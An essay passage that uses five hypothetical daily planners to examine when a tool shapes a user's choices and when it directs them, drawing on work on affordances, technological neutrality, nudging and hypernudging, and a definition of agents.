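# When a tool that shapes choices begins to make them: affordance, choice architecture and delegation

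## The question and a running example

People arrange their choices with tools such as diaries, shopping lists, timetables and, more recently, software that sorts options or proposes one. These tools affect what people do, and mostly their users want them to. The difficulty comes when a tool's output replaces the decision its user wanted help with. Several fields have concepts that bear on this. Design theorists use "affordances" for the possibilities for action that a thing offers a particular user. Behavioural economists call the way options are presented to a chooser "choice architecture". In writing on authority and organisations, "delegation" means giving another party the task of making a decision or carrying one out, while keeping the right to take that task back.

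Daily planners make a good test for all of these because nearly everyone has used one and developers can build them in very different ways. At seven o'clock on a Tuesday in March, Ines, a freelance translator, has a call with a client at eleven and a translation due on Thursday that still needs about five hours. Her tax return is due at the end of the month, and she has put off a dental check-up for two years. She would also like to swim, and a neighbour who suggested coffee at two is waiting for a reply. She could have any of five planners on her phone.

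The calendar shows what she has entered: the call at eleven, with white space around it, and her other tasks in the order she typed them.

The ranked list orders those tasks by a rule she chose, nearest deadline first. Coffee with the neighbour is at the top because that invitation expires soonest, followed by the translation and then the tax return. The check-up and the swim have no dates, so they are at the bottom.

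The single plan proposes a whole day: translation until a quarter to eleven, the call, translation again from one to three, an hour on the tax return, a phone call to the dentist and a swim at six. It does not include coffee. The accept, edit and dismiss buttons beneath it are all the same size.

The tuned plan has the same schedule, hour for hour. But for months the software has varied the presentation and kept whatever made Ines press "accept" more often. So the plan arrives at ten to seven, before she has looked at her messages. It lists the swim first, although the swim comes last in the day. At the top is a line of congratulations for keeping to her plan nine days running. The "accept" button fills the width of the screen, and "edit" is inside a menu.

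The booking agent shows the same day on a plain page with a stop button. If Ines doesn't press it by half past seven, the agent declines the coffee, books the dentist's next free appointment and pays for the swim.

At which step does Ines stop using the planner and start taking direction from it? Someone who thinks direction begins when something else plans her day will point to the single plan. Someone who objects to being influenced will point to the tuned plan, and someone who cares about who acts will say that nothing serious happens before the booking agent. Each answer has some merit, but they place the line at different steps.

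Most of these planners resemble products already on the market. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) introduced Daily Brief, a morning digest of a user's mail and calendar that sets priorities by the user's goals and suggests next steps. It falls somewhere between the ranked list and the single plan. Li (2026), in *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*, reported that it was free in the United States by September. Even more products resemble the booking agent. OpenAI's Dots can send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets them access, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that they were extended in December to subscribers paying $20 a month. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* covered a rival from Anthropic and named Meta's Muse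 as another. An important difference between these products and Ines's booking agent is that hers goes ahead unless she objects. Google designed Spark, its own acting assistant, to check with the user before it spends money or sends an email, and one of the examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is a refund request that the assistant starts only once the user approves.

The tuned plan is an invention for the sake of the argument, but it needs no technique that recommender systems lack.

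### Suggesting and acting

A recommender system is software that picks, out of many items, the few that a user will see. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), an essay on whether such systems can change who their users are, describes them as engines that determine what people see first and next. A recommender system usually estimates how the user would respond to each item, sorts the items by that estimate, and displays the top of the list. It bases the estimates on what the user did before and what other people with similar records did.

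Developers choose which response the system predicts, and their choice has changed over time. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by researchers at Spotify, traces this change. Early systems predicted ratings. Entries in the Netflix Prize, a public contest, were judged by how closely their predictions matched people's actual ratings. With the mobile web, developers turned to signals they could collect without anyone filling in a form, such as clicks, purchases and time spent on an item.

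The items can also be different ways of presenting the same thing, which is all the tuned plan requires. Suppose the chance that Ines accepts her plan, estimated from the records, is 55 per cent when it opens with the translation and 70 per cent when it opens with the swim. A system that ranks by predicted acceptance will open with the swim. Its calculation leaves out her deadlines and whether the day is a good one. The other planners don't need such predictions. The ranked list applies a rule, and a scheduling program could produce the single plan from deadlines and durations alone.

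Abdollahpouri and colleagues observe that for two decades recommenders ranked options while people evaluated them and acted. A newer kind of assistant, which they and others call an agent, plans a task in several steps and carries it out. In their example, a user asks for the cheapest nonstop flight to Tokyo and a refundable hotel, and the agent books both. For Ines, the difference is that a suggestion has no further effect if she ignores it, while an action the agent has taken remains in effect if she does nothing.

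Abdollahpouri and colleagues propose three considerations for judging how well a task suits an agent: how fully the user can state her preferences beforehand, whether a machine can check the result, and how much harm a mistake would do and how easily she could reverse it. They rate reordering printer paper well on all three and planning a honeymoon poorly, though these ratings are their own judgements, not measurements. A day is hard to rate because it contains both kinds of task. The booking agent treats a dental appointment and coffee with a neighbour alike, although software can check whether the appointment fits the calendar, while Ines may have to think before she knows whether the coffee is worth an hour of translation.

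### Influence, settlement and harm

The worry that a planner runs its user's life combines three questions: whether the tool influences the choice, whether it settles the choice, and whether that is bad for the user. The answer to each question differs among the planners.

The planner influences Ines if she acts differently with it than she would have without it. By that measure, all five probably influence her. Even the calendar does, since seeing an empty afternoon makes it easier to say yes to coffee, and a reminder of the call changes what she does at eleven. But influence isn't enough for direction, because a paper diary influences its owner without directing her.

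A tool settles a choice when its output fixes what happens and the user makes no further decision. The booking agent does this every morning that Ines doesn't press the stop button. It can do so without influencing her. If she would have planned exactly the same Tuesday herself, the agent made no difference to her day, but she still didn't decide on it. The tuned plan may change many of her days over a year without settling any of them, because she makes the final decision each day. Whether the single plan settles a choice depends on Ines. One morning she reads it and moves the swim to lunchtime, and another morning she presses "accept" while half asleep.

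*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposed framework for governing humanlike AI systems, makes a related distinction between whether a user's beliefs are accurate and whether her decisions are her own. Everything on Ines's screen may be true, yet the order and warmth of the presentation may shape her decision more than her own judgement does. The framework adds that people don't defend themselves against influence they don't experience as pressure, and that someone who has gradually handed over her judgement may be perfectly content. If that is right, asking Ines whether she likes her planner will not show whether she or the planner is deciding.

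She is not necessarily worse off, either. The booking agent gets her to the dentist after two years of delay, which she may well appreciate. The calendar leaves every decision to her, and she may forget the tax return and pay a fine. The tuned plan can push her towards a better day than she would have chosen, or a worse one. Brown finds both good and bad effects even within a single kind of system, the recommender. Recommenders that go by behaviour frustrate people's second-order desires, which are desires about which of their desires to have or act on. Such a system records that she watched videos until one in the morning, but not that she wished she hadn't. But recommendations also prompt people to ask whether this is really who they are, and Brown thinks that asking can help them understand themselves better.

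Some people will reply that being steered is bad for Ines however well her days turn out. They may be right, but that is a claim about the value of making one's own choices, and it needs an argument beyond the fact that she is being influenced.

### Steering and executing

The five planners seem to form a scale, with the software doing a little more at each step. Engineers have long described automation this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and the levels of driving automation follow the same pattern. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs every action, a collaborator shares the planning and the work, a consultant supplies preferences while the agent leads, an approver steps in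 for failures and risky actions, and an observer can only watch.

Most of the planners fit on a scale based on the user's role. With the calendar and the ranked list, Ines is an operator. With the single plan she is something like a collaborator, and with the booking agent she is close to an approver, or to an observer on the mornings when she sleeps past half past seven. The tuned plan is the exception, because Ines has the same role in it as in the single plan. In both, she receives a proposal and may accept, edit or dismiss it. The scale therefore gives both plans the same rank and doesn't show the feature that makes the tuned plan troubling.

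Laying out the differences one by one shows why.

| Planner | Who or what composes the day | What determines the presentation | What happens if Ines does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Ines | A standard layout | Nothing |
| Ranked list | Ines | Her own rule | Nothing |
| Single plan | The software | A standard layout | Nothing |
| Tuned plan | The software | Her record of acceptances | Nothing |
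| Booking agent | The software | A standard layout | Bookings, payments and a refusal go out |

The tuned plan and the booking agent each differ from the single plan in one column, but not the same one. The tuned plan steers, meaning it changes what Ines decides, while the booking agent executes, meaning it carries out a decision. Either can occur without the other. The tuned plan steers but leaves Ines to ring the dentist herself. If she wrote out her plan for Tuesday on Monday night and the agent only made the bookings, it would execute a great deal and steer hardly at all. Developers could also combine the two in an agent that had learnt which displays keep her from pressing the stop button.

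Using a different measure of autonomy is of limited help. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria, lists three ways to measure an agent's autonomy: by how it performs tasks, by its role towards the user, and by the user's role towards it. None of them measures how much the presentation of options shifts a choice. The same survey puts the risk of over-reliance at level one of the scale based on the agent's role, so even on that scale a user can depend too much on software before it becomes autonomous.

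When asked about their own preferences, people do not seem to think in terms of a single ladder either. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) had 289 American adults each consider nine everyday tasks from a pool of 45 and say how much of each they would want an AI system to do. Respondents who wanted the AI to take the lead also wanted it to do more of the task. Once the researchers had adjusted for other factors, how much collaboration respondents thought a task needed made no difference to how much of it they wanted the AI to do. Those open to some automation then described in their own words how the system should work. In about 66 per cent of the usable answers they asked for help or suggestions, in 48 per cent they asked the system to do the job itself, and in a quarter they asked for both. For appointment scheduling, 77 per cent wanted it to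 act. One respondent wanted it to find the times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment", a step that Ines's agent omits.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour a bounded autonomy in which the human often keeps the final say. Their figures support the preference for bounded autonomy better than the claim about the final say, since only about 9 per cent of the answers explicitly reserved review, approval or a veto. The tasks were also hypothetical, and the respondents knew AI unusually well. The survey is decent evidence that people separate doing from deciding when asked to imagine an assistant, but they may behave differently with a real one.

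### Where a boundary might run

If no single scale orders the planners, the distinction between using a tool and taking direction from it has to depend on some particular feature. There are at least four candidate features, and they sort the planners differently.

One way to draw the boundary is by how the tool selects its outputs. The calendar repeats what Ines entered, the ranked list applies a rule, and the single plan fits tasks into hours. The tuned plan is selected for how likely she is to accept it. This puts the boundary between the single plan and the tuned plan, but an observer would have to inspect the software to find it, because both plans schedule the day identically.

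The boundary might instead depend on how the user treats the plan she receives. In that case, a planner's design alone doesn't determine which side it falls on. The same plan is advice on a morning when Ines checks it against her own sense of the day, and closer to an instruction on a morning when she doesn't. The planner can therefore fall on different sides of the boundary within a single week, and the balance may shift as she gets used to it.

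Or it might depend on who sets the goals. An agent that books a day to Ines's specification serves her goals, however much it does without being asked, while a simple list ordered to favour businesses that pay the developer serves someone else's. Wheeler and colleagues note that a competent agent may also work towards its provider's commercial aims. Whose goals a daily planner serves is hard to judge, because Ines has never written hers down, and the goals that software infers from her behaviour will be partly hers and partly made up.

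The remaining candidate is what she could still do without the tool. If she lost the planner for a week, could she plan a Tuesday herself, and would she know which considerations to weigh against each other? Even the calendar, which composes and recommends nothing, can fail this test if its owner can no longer say what she has on that day without it.

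## Affordances and the neutrality of tools

A simpler test than any of these would be whether a tool shapes what its user does. The paper diary already counts against this test, but one example doesn't settle much. Some philosophers also hold that the way objects shape conduct is a moral matter in its own right. Judging the test requires an account of how a thing with no aims of its own can shape an action.

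### What a thing offers and what its user notices

The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance". In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, he defines the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal", whether good or bad. For example, a horizontal, flat, extended and rigid surface will support a person, and if it is also knee-high, she can sit on it. Knee-high is lower for a child than for an adult, so a ledge may be a seat for one and not the other, which means nobody can identify an affordance by measuring the object alone.

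An affordance still exists when a person doesn't need it or notice it. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had held that a postbox attracts a person only while she has a letter to post. Gibson replied that it affords posting to any letter-writer in a community with a postal system, whatever she needs that day, though her needs affect whether she notices. She can also be wrong about what a thing affords, as when someone walks into a closed glass door.

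By this definition, the single plan and the tuned plan offer Ines the same affordances. Moving "edit" into a menu adds a tap, but she can still edit. The tuning changes how readily she notices each possibility and how easily she can act on it.

Donald Norman brought the term "affordance" into design and later regretted how designers used it. In *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, Norman (1999) explains that he had meant perceived affordances, the actions a user believes are possible. On a screen, designers control little else. People can touch any point on a touchscreen, whatever it displays, so a drawn button only shows where a touch will have an effect, and it works because users have learnt the convention. To prevent clicking, a designer would have to do something like lock the mouse button whenever the cursor was in the wrong place.

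Norman asks designers whether the user sees an action as meaningful and knows what it will do. If Ines sees the booking agent's stop button but believes she can press it at any time before lunch, she is wrong about what it affords her after half past seven.

### From request to refusal

In *Theorizing Affordances*, Davis and Chouinard (2016) object that researchers often treat an affordance as either present or absent. A staircase can be easy, difficult or impossible to climb, depending on its angle. The paper proposes six terms for such differences.

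"Request" and "demand" describe pressure on the user. A request favours one course of action but leaves others workable, while a demand makes one course seem inevitable. "Encourage", "discourage" and "refuse" describe designs that make something the user already wants to do easier, harder or seemingly impossible. "Allow" describes designs that don't push her either way. All six verbs are figurative, since a design has no intentions of its own. On an online form, the boxes with red stars are demands, because she can't submit the form until she fills them in, and the other boxes are requests.

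The planners fit the scheme roughly as follows.

| Planner | Closest term | Feature that puts it there |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Allow | Ines can enter any task at any hour |
| Ranked list | Request | The nearest deadline is at the top, but she can start anywhere |
| Single plan | Request | The screen proposes one day, with equal buttons for accepting, editing and dismissing it |
| Tuned plan | Encourage accepting, discourage editing | "Accept" fills the width of the screen and "edit" is inside a menu |
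| Booking agent | Encourage the planned day, discourage any other | The planned day needs no action, and any other day needs a tap by half past seven |

The booking agent fits the scheme worst, because the scheme grades how a design affects what a person does, and the agent makes the dentist appointment itself. The half-past-seven limit could be called a demand, but only on a morning when Ines wants a different day and is awake to ask for it.

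Davis and Chouinard add that the right term depends on the user as well as the object. A user has to know about a function, have the skill to use it, and live among people and institutions that accept her using it. Gmail long had a feature for unsending messages, several clicks deep in its settings, but neither Davis nor Chouinard knew about it, so for them sending a message was final. Davis later applied the scheme to cases in work, policing and housing in *'Affordances' for Machine Learning*, again cautioning that features shape a technology's effects without determining them.

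### The dispute over neutrality

If design shapes conduct, objects themselves may favour some ways of living over others. Proponents of the instrumental view deny this. They hold that a tool is only a means, and that whatever is good or bad about it lies in the people who make and use it. Joseph Pitt (2014) defends this view unusually explicitly in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies*. He defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, one that motivates action. By this definition a bridge has no values, because it cannot endorse anything.

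In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller sets out Pitt's argument against the claim that artefacts contain values. If they did in any interesting sense, Pitt argues, people could identify those values by examining the artefacts. People can't, so the claim is either false or trivial. Pitt asks his reader to find the value in an engineer's drawing of an overpass. The drawing gives numbers for the clearance and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing in it makes either number a value. He also asks whose values a university football stadium would contain, given that the president sees prestige in it and the players see a route to a professional career.

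Pitt chose the overpass to answer a famous example. In the preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, Langdon Winner returns to his 1980 claim that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over Long Island's parkways to keep buses out. This would have made the beaches hard to reach for poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on buses. If Winner is right, the low bridges had the effect of a discriminatory rule, which Moses would have had to defend in public. The history is doubtful, and Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls the story "counterfactual". Winner responds that, whatever one thinks of these bridges, they are a reason to look for other cases. The history may not matter much for the argument with Pitt. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, points out that Pitt says artefacts *cannot* embody values, so even an imaginary bridge could refute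 him.

A defender of Pitt can still say that the values in the story were Moses's own. That reply works less well against Peter-Paul Verbeek's version of the opposing view, which doesn't need a designer with a motive. In *Materializing Morality* (2006), Verbeek argues that things in use change both how the world appears to people and what they do in it. They amplify some aspects of the world and reduce others. An ultrasound scan makes it easy to measure the thickness of a fetus's neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome, so parents come to see the pregnancy in terms of health, disease and a decision they may have to make. Things also invite some actions and inhibit others. Revolving doors keep draughts out of a building, as their designers intended, but they also keep out people in wheelchairs.

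Someone on Pitt's side can accept all of this, because effects are not values and Pitt's argument is compatible with a low bridge stopping a bus. Verbeek also concedes that designers can't predict how people will use a thing. The telephone, for example, began as an aid for people who were hard of hearing, and it changed social life only because people put it to another use. People also experience the same object differently. Verbeek writes that a gun makes the person holding it a potential gunman. Miller, who broadly sympathises with Verbeek, carried a rifle for about three years of military service, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. By contrast, Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, recalled feeling like a superhero.

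Pitt's critics reply that he looks for values in the wrong description of an artefact. Miller suggests that an artefact embodies a value when it has a value-laden function, certain physical features are necessary to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. Heyndels finds Miller's case unconvincing but still thinks Pitt is wrong, because a list of measurements leaves out the purpose that makes an object a bridge. Investigators can discover purposes and functions by ordinary empirical means, and in some cases they will discover values along with them.

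Heyndels seems to have the better of this exchange. Pitt's drawing shows only that values are not among a bridge's dimensions, which few people would dispute. The two also disagree partly about the word "value". Heyndels uses it for the thing endorsed, such as fairness, while Pitt uses it for the endorsing, which only people can do. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, assess a further exchange between Pitt and David Morrow. But Pitt's thesis is about where values are, while Verbeek's is mainly about how objects affect perception and action, so a person could accept both that values belong only to people and that every tool changes what its users do.

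### A speed bump, a map and a calendar

Verbeek's view explains a speed bump well. A driver slows down for a road sign because she understands it, and for a bump because it could damage her car. By Miller's test, the bump embodies the value of safety, since a raised strip across a road has hardly any other use. An instrumentalist would reply that the council wanted safety and used asphalt to get it. This reply rightly places responsibility with the council, but it accounts less well for the ambulance driver, who must also slow down although nobody on the council wanted her to.

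Critics in the Netherlands objected that steering people with objects like this attacks their freedom. Verbeek answers that laws limit freedom too, and few people protest laws against murder. He admits that laws, unlike most designs, come about democratically.

A map that leaves out footpaths is a better case for Pitt. A walker who plans her route with it goes round by the road. The path across the field still affords walking, in Gibson's sense, but she doesn't know it is there. On the instrumental view, the mapmaker was drawing for motorists and the walker bought the wrong map. The omission doesn't express a value by Miller's test either, because it has the ordinary purpose of making the map easier to read in a car. But it still affects her choice, because she can't weigh the path against the road if she doesn't know the path exists. So a tool can shape a choice even when neither its maker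 nor its design favours any particular outcome.

Suppose Ines's calendar divides the day into half-hour slots. A four-minute call to the dentist fills a box as large as half an hour of translation, so her morning looks full before it is, and she may put off the call again. The designer probably just wanted a tidy page. Pitt's supporters can point out that Ines is free to write two tasks in one box or ignore the lines. Verbeek's can answer that the grid makes the day look like a row of equal blocks before she decides anything. How much this changes what people do is an empirical question, and Norman advises answering such questions by watching people use the tool rather than by arguing.

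### Why shaping is too weak a test

The map and the calendar are clearly tools, and they shape their users' choices. If shaping were enough for direction, the walker would be taking direction from her map. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* makes the broader claim that all technologies "augment and configure us", even the clock that regiments daily life. That claim is plausible, and if it is true, shaping can't distinguish any tool from any other. The argument here doesn't depend on it, because a few ordinary tools that shape choices without directing them are enough to show that shaping is not a test of direction.

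Neither view of neutrality distinguishes between the five planners. If Pitt is right, all five are neutral, and any complaint Ines has about the tuned plan is against its developers. If Verbeek is right, even the calendar mediates her choices, just as the tuned plan does. Shaping may still matter morally. Verbeek concludes that designers, who can't avoid influencing people, should take responsibility for how they do it.

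The boundary between shaping a choice and directing it may depend on how strong the shaping is. Davis and Chouinard's scheme suggests that it falls between "encourage" and "demand". A user whom a design encourages to do one thing can do another with modest difficulty, while a user who faces a demand can't, or thinks she can't. They contrast a rope fence, which "requests" that people keep out, with an electric fence, which "demands" it. It is reasonable to think that a design starts to direct a choice when the user has no alternatives left.

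But many demands don't direct anyone. A calendar that won't save an entry without a date makes a demand in this sense, but nobody would say it runs its owner's life. The tuned plan, by contrast, makes no demands, although it is the planner most clearly built to change what Ines decides. The booking agent doesn't need to make a demand either, because it can fill her day while she sleeps.

One could count only demands about what she does with her day, and disregard demands about how she enters it. That would settle the case of the missing date, but not those of the tuned plan and the sleeping user. The line would also depend on what the user knows. In another of Davis and Chouinard's examples, a sign warning of an electric fence is a demand to most people, but only a request to someone who has seen cows touch the fence safely. If Ines has never opened the menu on her tuned plan, then as far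 as she knows she must take the whole day or dismiss it. Once a friend shows her the menu, the same screen merely discourages editing. This is consistent with Davis and Chouinard's account, since they describe their terms as points on a continuum with porous boundaries. They also note that people get round demands, as Twitter users did by stringing posts together to escape the 140-character limit.

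Even a precise scale of this kind would measure only how hard it is for Ines to do something else. A full-width "accept" button would get the same grade whether a designer chose it because it looked neat or the software kept it because she pressed it more often.

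## Choice architecture and whether it needs an architect

Those two buttons differ only in how they came to be on the screen. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether this difference matters, and in particular about whether the term "choice architecture" implies that someone arranged the choices.

The term "choice architecture" comes from *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. It also covers what happens to someone who doesn't choose. Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, recounts their example of a cafeteria. People are more inclined to take food at eye level than food above or below it, so a manager can get more of them to eat fruit by moving it to eye level. This is a nudge, a change in the arrangement that predictably alters what people choose without removing an option or changing its cost much. Banning cake or taxing it heavily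 would not be a nudge.

The requirement that a nudge be easy to avoid is harder to apply than it looks. Many employers enrol their staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Employees can still opt out, but they have to find the form and spend an evening thinking about pensions. Changing the tuned plan takes Ines less effort, since she can reach "edit" with one extra tap. Both count as nudges if the effort is small, and how small it is depends on how busy the person is.

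### The inevitability argument

Sunstein has long answered critics of nudging by saying that nobody can avoid it. The argument has four steps:

1. People always meet a choice in some arrangement. A form has to list one option before another, and something has to happen to those who leave it blank.
2. The arrangement affects what they choose.
3. An arrangement that affects choices is choice architecture, whether or not anyone planned it.
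4. So choice architecture is present wherever people choose, and it is pointless to object to it in general.

Sunstein himself holds that choice architecture exists whether or not anyone planned it. In *The Ethics of Nudging* (2014), he writes that "Nature itself nudges; so does the weather". A shorter piece with the same title, published on Verfassungsblog in 2015, adds that a government nudges even if it doesn't want to.

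Sunstein's argument is only meant to stop people from rejecting nudges as a class. He doesn't say that every nudge is acceptable. His example is a country that presumes its voters support the incumbent unless they indicate otherwise, a default that would be objectionable even though citizens could opt out. Officials have to explain the defaults they set, and the freedom to opt out doesn't entitle them to set any default they like.

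Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, grants that some choices have to come with a default, because people who had to decide everything explicitly would run out of attention. With the pension form, the employer has only three options. It can enrol people unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or refuse to let them proceed until they answer. The last option sets no default, but it is mildly coercive, and the order of the two answers may still sway a few people.

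But Koralus denies that design is unavoidable just because framing is. Every city has a layout, but the streets of many old towns took shape gradually and without a planner, as people built in response to one constraint after another. Someone could stretch "urban planning" to cover those towns, and even call uncharted rainforest garden architecture. Koralus doesn't see what this would achieve. If "choice architecture" covers both a romantic moon and a form written by a team of behavioural scientists, the term also no longer helps anyone ask whether the form deserves more suspicion than the moon.

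The best reply on Sunstein's side is that leaving an arrangement alone becomes a decision once those in charge know its effects. Nobody designed the old town's dangerous junction, but if the council knows about the accidents and does nothing, it has decided to keep the junction as it is. Similarly, an employer who learns that most staff stay with whatever the form gives them can't go on treating the default as accidental. Sunstein goes further and doubts that the distinction between acting and omitting to act is coherent. Koralus answers that a government, at least, has to draw it, because a liberal government must leave alone many things that it may not do itself.

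This reply works for pension forms, which somebody has to write, but not for the weather. Even for forms, it shows only that the employer is responsible for the default, and people can be responsible for things they didn't design. Once the makers of Ines's calendar learn that its half-hour slots make her mornings look full, they have some responsibility for keeping the slots, but they still didn't choose them to make her put off the dentist. So Sunstein is right that it is pointless to object to frames as such, and Koralus is right that people can still object to frames that somebody built to influence them.

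### How much arrangements matter

The inevitability argument also depends on the claim that arrangements affect choices, and the evidence for that is uneven. Defaults provide the most striking figures. In several European countries that treat everyone as an organ donor unless they object, 98 or 99 per cent of people remain donors. A 2019 review of 58 studies by Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults generally worked, but mostly with smaller effects. The donor figures also count everyone who did nothing, including people who never knew they had a choice.

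The dispute over nudges in general is about publication bias. Suppose ten teams test a reminder letter that has no effect. Two find by chance that it works, and journals publish only those two results. Anyone who averages the published studies will conclude that reminder letters work. Statisticians can estimate how many null results are missing and correct the average. Koralus cites a 2022 reanalysis in which Maier and colleagues argued that no evidence for nudging remained after such a correction.

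That finding counts against the idea that almost any rearrangement will change what people choose, although a pooled average near zero is compatible with a few strong nudges among many useless ones. Koralus observes that researchers have had to work hard to find framing effects that make a significant difference, and that experience weakens some of them. For example, the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it, is weaker among people who trade often. For many choices, then, a large number of equivalent frames would produce roughly the same results, so the second step of the inevitability argument holds only for some choices.

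An average effect also doesn't show who responded. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) reviews studies of calorie labels and graphic warnings on sugary drinks. Both seem to have more effect on people without self-control problems than on the people they were meant to help. People in a large sample said they would pay an average of about a dollar to avoid seeing the drink warnings. Home energy reports save households money on average, yet some households would pay not to receive them. A label can therefore shift average behavior in the intended direction and still leave people worse off overall, if those who change their diet were already healthy and the rest only feel ashamed.

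One response is to stop showing everyone the same arrangement. That requires something that can tell people apart and choose an arrangement for each.

### From one cafeteria to many

In the narrower sense that Koralus's objection requires, a choice architect is someone who selects an arrangement because of its likely effect on the choice. The architect decides which option to favour and how, for example by setting a default, ordering the options in a particular way or saying what other people do. Although inventing the possible arrangements may take imagination, software can pick one as well as a person can, and much faster, because picking requires only a goal and some record of how people responded before.

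Someone may still be responsible for what the software selects. The developers of the tuned plan may be unable to say why Ines saw the swim first on a particular Tuesday. But they chose the program's goal of raising acceptance, the parts of the screen it could vary and the records it would learn from, and they decided to release it. If an employer would be answerable for a pension default that a consultant picked, it is hard to see why the developers would be less answerable for a layout that their program picked.

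Susser asks what would happen if the cafeteria "were arranged differently for every person who walked in the door". A manager could hardly do this with shelves and trays, but websites and apps do it routinely. Susser calls this an adaptive choice architecture. The legal scholar Karen Yeung had already coined "hypernudge" for the same development. A hypernudge draws on large amounts of data about a person and keeps revising the arrangement as the person responds.

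One of Susser's examples comes from the ride-hailing company Uber. Its app used to show drivers a coloured map of rising demand with the exact premium they would earn in each area. In October 2015 Uber removed the figures but kept the colours. Drivers who had learnt to follow the colours could keep doing so, though the map no longer showed what a trip would be worth. A new design can therefore make use of habits that an earlier one created. Uber changed the map for drivers in general, however, so the example illustrates the influence of design better than it illustrates tailoring to one person.

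Susser thinks people have trouble noticing any of this, because someone used to a phone attends to the message and not to the screen around it, just as someone used to a hammer attends to the nail. Koralus adds that customers in a real cafeteria all see that the fruit has moved and can complain about it together. If one person gets a warning about sugar and her neighbour doesn't, they have no common experience to discuss. Ines could compare her tuned plan with a friend's and learn very little, because the two screens would differ for reasons neither of them could see.

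Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, is less alarmed and argues that hypernudging differs from ordinary nudging "by degree and not by kind". In Danaher's view, no arrangement of choices was ever neutral, and people's preferences have always come partly from forces outside their control. The Church, for example, influenced the choices of ordinary Europeans in pervasive and restrictive ways for centuries. Danaher adds that personalisation often serves preferences the user has already expressed, which makes it less like manipulation than a single design imposed on everybody is. Danaher still worries about profit-seeking companies and about malicious parties who might take over such a system, and expects that individuals would need the law's help against them.

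Danaher seems right that there is no difference in kind. An experienced waiter also adapts the arrangement to the person when he remembers that one regular orders dessert if he describes it and another if he leaves the menu. But the differences in degree matter. A cafeteria manager who watches sales responds to hundreds of customers at once, so the shelves will stay as they were if Ines learns to look past the top one. If she learns to look past the tuned plan's opening line, the software will register fewer acceptances and use her resistance as data for choosing another. The waiter can also adjust when she resists, but he sees her only once a month and has other customers to serve.

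### A test for an architect

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) helps to state exactly what the waiter and the tuned plan have in common and the calendar lacks. It describes an agent, roughly, as a system that acts as it does because of what its actions will bring about. The test is whether the system would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set another price if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

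Their worked example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only three times in four. Going right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3, so it goes right. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the mouse will go left once it has had enough trials to learn this.

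Adapted to choice architecture, the test is whether the system would arrange the options differently if its arrangements affected the user's choices differently and it had the chance to learn of the change. Suppose the software behind the tuned plan can start the plan for the same day with the translation, the swim or the tax return.

| The plan opens with | Ines accepts it | Ines accepts it if the rates are reversed |
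|---|---|---|
| The tax return | 40% of the time | 70% of the time |
| The translation | 55% of the time | 55% of the time |
| The swim | 70% of the time | 40% of the time |

With the rates in the middle column, the software shows the swim first. With those in the last column, and enough mornings to learn them, it would show the tax return first. The only difference is how Ines responds to seeing each one at the top, so the tuned plan passes the test. The calendar would look the same in both cases, because its layout depends only on what she typed. If its grid happens to make her put off the dentist, the grid is like the rock in the pipe.

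A tool can respond to the user and still fail the test. The ranked list changes every day as deadlines approach, but if seeing the nearest deadline at the top somehow made Ines ignore it, the list would keep it there, because her rule puts it there. The single plan also fails as long as the software fits tasks into hours without regard to how she reacts to the result. The booking agent is an agent in Kenton's sense, since it would presumably ring another dentist if the usual one stopped answering. But it adapts to whether the bookings succeed. Its plain page would stay plain even if she pressed the stop button every morning, so it is not a choice architect, although it does more than any of the other planners.

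Learning the rates is harder than it looks from the table. If Ines has seen each layout on twenty mornings, 70 per cent means fourteen acceptances and 55 per cent means eleven, a difference that could easily be luck. A program that picks the layout with the highest observed rate will tend to pick lucky ones, for much the same reason that journals overstate the effects of nudges. The tuned plan may therefore steer Ines less effectively than one would expect from its records. It would still pass the test, which depends only on what the arrangement responds to.

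### Where the adapting happens

Now suppose the planner on Ines's phone has a screen that will never change. Its designer tested the three layouts on a thousand people, found that the swim-first version got the most acceptances, built it into the app and then left the company. Is the app a choice architect?

Kenton and colleagues address the same difficulty using a thermostat. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat won't adapt. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. They apply the same reasoning to much of machine learning. A trained program is usually frozen, but the training process would have produced a different program in a different environment. They recommend including the process of creation when detecting goal-directed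 behaviour.

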